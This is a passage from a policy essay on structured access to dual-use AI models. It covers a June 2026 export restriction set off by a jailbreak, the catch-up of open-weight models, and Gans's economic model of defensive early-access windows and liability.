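In 2022 Shevlane suggested that a trusted and neutral third party could decide which uses to permit. Such a body would have no product to protect, and users could apply once for access to several companies' models. But it would need up-to-date information about what each model can do, and Anthropic alone released three versions of Mythos between June and November. Developers could keep control of the technical safeguards and let the outside body check credentials and hear appeals. None of the programmes in the table above leaves its decisions to such a body, and the only outside participant is the US government.

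### The US export restriction of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and said it was deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. Later that month, a jailbreak prompted the government to restrict exports of both models over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide, including for American customers.

The restriction lasted a few weeks. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, with the new classifier that blocked the jailbreak. Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations that the government had approved, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. In September Anthropic was still working with the government on access for foreign partners.

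By November, vetted organisations could get Mythos 5.2 through the two verification programmes. The government still takes part in reviewing every new application for Specialized Access, which covers the most sensitive cases.

There are good arguments for involving a government. It may know about threats that a company doesn't, it answers to voters, and it can apply one rule to every developer. It has no product to sell, which partly answers the objection to private gatekeepers. But the June restriction was far less targeted than the classifier that replaced it. People who used Fable 5 to write reports or analyse data lost access because of a flaw in its cybersecurity safeguards. Foreign customers also learned that another country's government could cut them off.

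Shevlane counted the power to withdraw a model as an advantage of structured access. In June, that power allowed Anthropic to comply with the order, which it could not have done with a model whose weights it had published. But the same power makes customers dependent on whoever can use it. A foreign company that worries about losing access has a reason to choose an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off. If many companies did so, restrictions meant to control dangerous capabilities would increase demand for models without access controls.

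### How open-weight models limit the benefit

Verifying users keeps a capability restricted only until someone publishes an open-weight model that also has it. That model's developer could filter the training data to keep the capability out, but nobody has shown that this works for hacking skills.

The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed ones. If they match Mythos Preview at hacking within a year, as Millidge expected, restricting that model will keep its capabilities from attackers until spring 2027 at the latest.

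How far a model lags in general ability is only a rough guide to how far it lags in a particular skill. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 in overall ability but was well behind it at writing exploits. An open-weight model could similarly be strong overall and weak at hacking, or the reverse if its developer trained it heavily on security tasks. An older model may also be enough to attack a poorly defended network.

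Even so, a lag of some months can help defenders repeatedly. By the time an open-weight model catches up with Mythos Preview, verified defenders will have something stronger. If the lag stays the same, they will always be some months ahead of people who rely on open models and can use each new model to look for flaws before attackers have an equivalent. Mosk's study of early access to Mythos Preview suggests that defenders do use this time.

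A few months help defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can often fix a flaw and distribute the patch within days, but society can't immunize people against every virus someone might design. Better screening of DNA orders and faster vaccine production would help, but they take longer to put in place.

### Gans's model of staged access and liability

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses an economic model of a bank and an attacker to study how long defenders should have an AI model to themselves. Both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in.

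That difference makes thorough repair valuable. Suppose the software has ten flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one that remains. With no repairs, the chance of a breach is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the bank repairs six, the chance falls to 34%, and if it repairs nine, to 10%. Each of the first six repairs lowers the chance by about 5 percentage points on average, and each of the next three by about 8. (These numbers are invented, as are those below.)

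In Gans's model, policymakers make two choices:

- The defensive window is the period in which the bank has access to the AI model and the attacker doesn't. It gives the bank time to remove flaws before an attack can begin.
- Liability is how much of the harm from a breach the bank has to pay for. It determines how hard the bank works during that time.

Gans finds that even with a window, partial liability can be better than full liability, which makes the bank bear the whole cost of its carelessness. A bank with more to lose repairs more flaws, but an attacker who expects those repairs will hurry to find a flaw first. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents. A longer window reduces this problem because the bank does more of its repair work while the attacker is shut out. If the bank starts with few flaws, a long enough window makes full liability best.

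A long window also delays everyone else who would benefit from the model. The best policy may be to release the model immediately, to stage access, or to withhold it, depending on how much those people lose from the delay.

The following example is much simpler than Gans's model and leaves out liability and the attacker's hurry. Suppose that immediate release would cause 100 units of harm through unrepaired flaws, and that every three months of exclusive access lets defenders halve the remaining harm. The first month of delay prevents about 21 units of harm, the second 16, the third 13, and the seventh 5.2. Defenders should keep exclusive access as long as the harm prevented by another month outweighs the benefits lost by waiting.

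| Net benefit of each month of broad access | Best choice |
|---|---|
| 25 units | Release immediately |
| 15 units | Wait two months |
| 5 units | Wait seven months |
| Less than zero | Withhold |

The last row covers models whose harms outweigh their benefits even after defenders have repaired what they can. Open-weight models limit how long the delays in the other rows are useful. If an equivalent open model appears after four months, there is no point in waiting seven, because after the fourth month the delay affects only people who follow the rules.

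Gans also considers AI progress that helps the bank and the attacker equally in finding flaws. Such progress makes staged access the best choice in a wider range of situations, but it doesn't necessarily lengthen the early-access window. This fits cybersecurity in 2026 fairly well, since new models help both sides and defenders can check more code in each month of early access.

Anthropic has in effect used separate windows for different skills, rather than a single window for all of them. The public got Fable 5 nine weeks after Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview, but with classifiers that blocked the most dangerous cyber skills. In September, Anthropic then let more people search for flaws while still blocking exploits. This approach lets most users benefit sooner than they would if Anthropic had to release or withhold everything together.

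Gans's result on liability also raises a question about who receives early access. A bank that pays for its breaches has a strong reason to use early access well. Volunteers who maintain open-source software usually lose little when someone exploits it, and they may not have time to act on hundreds of reports. Without money or staff, early access could achieve very little for them. Anthropic's credits pay for more use of the model, but not for people to check and apply its patches.
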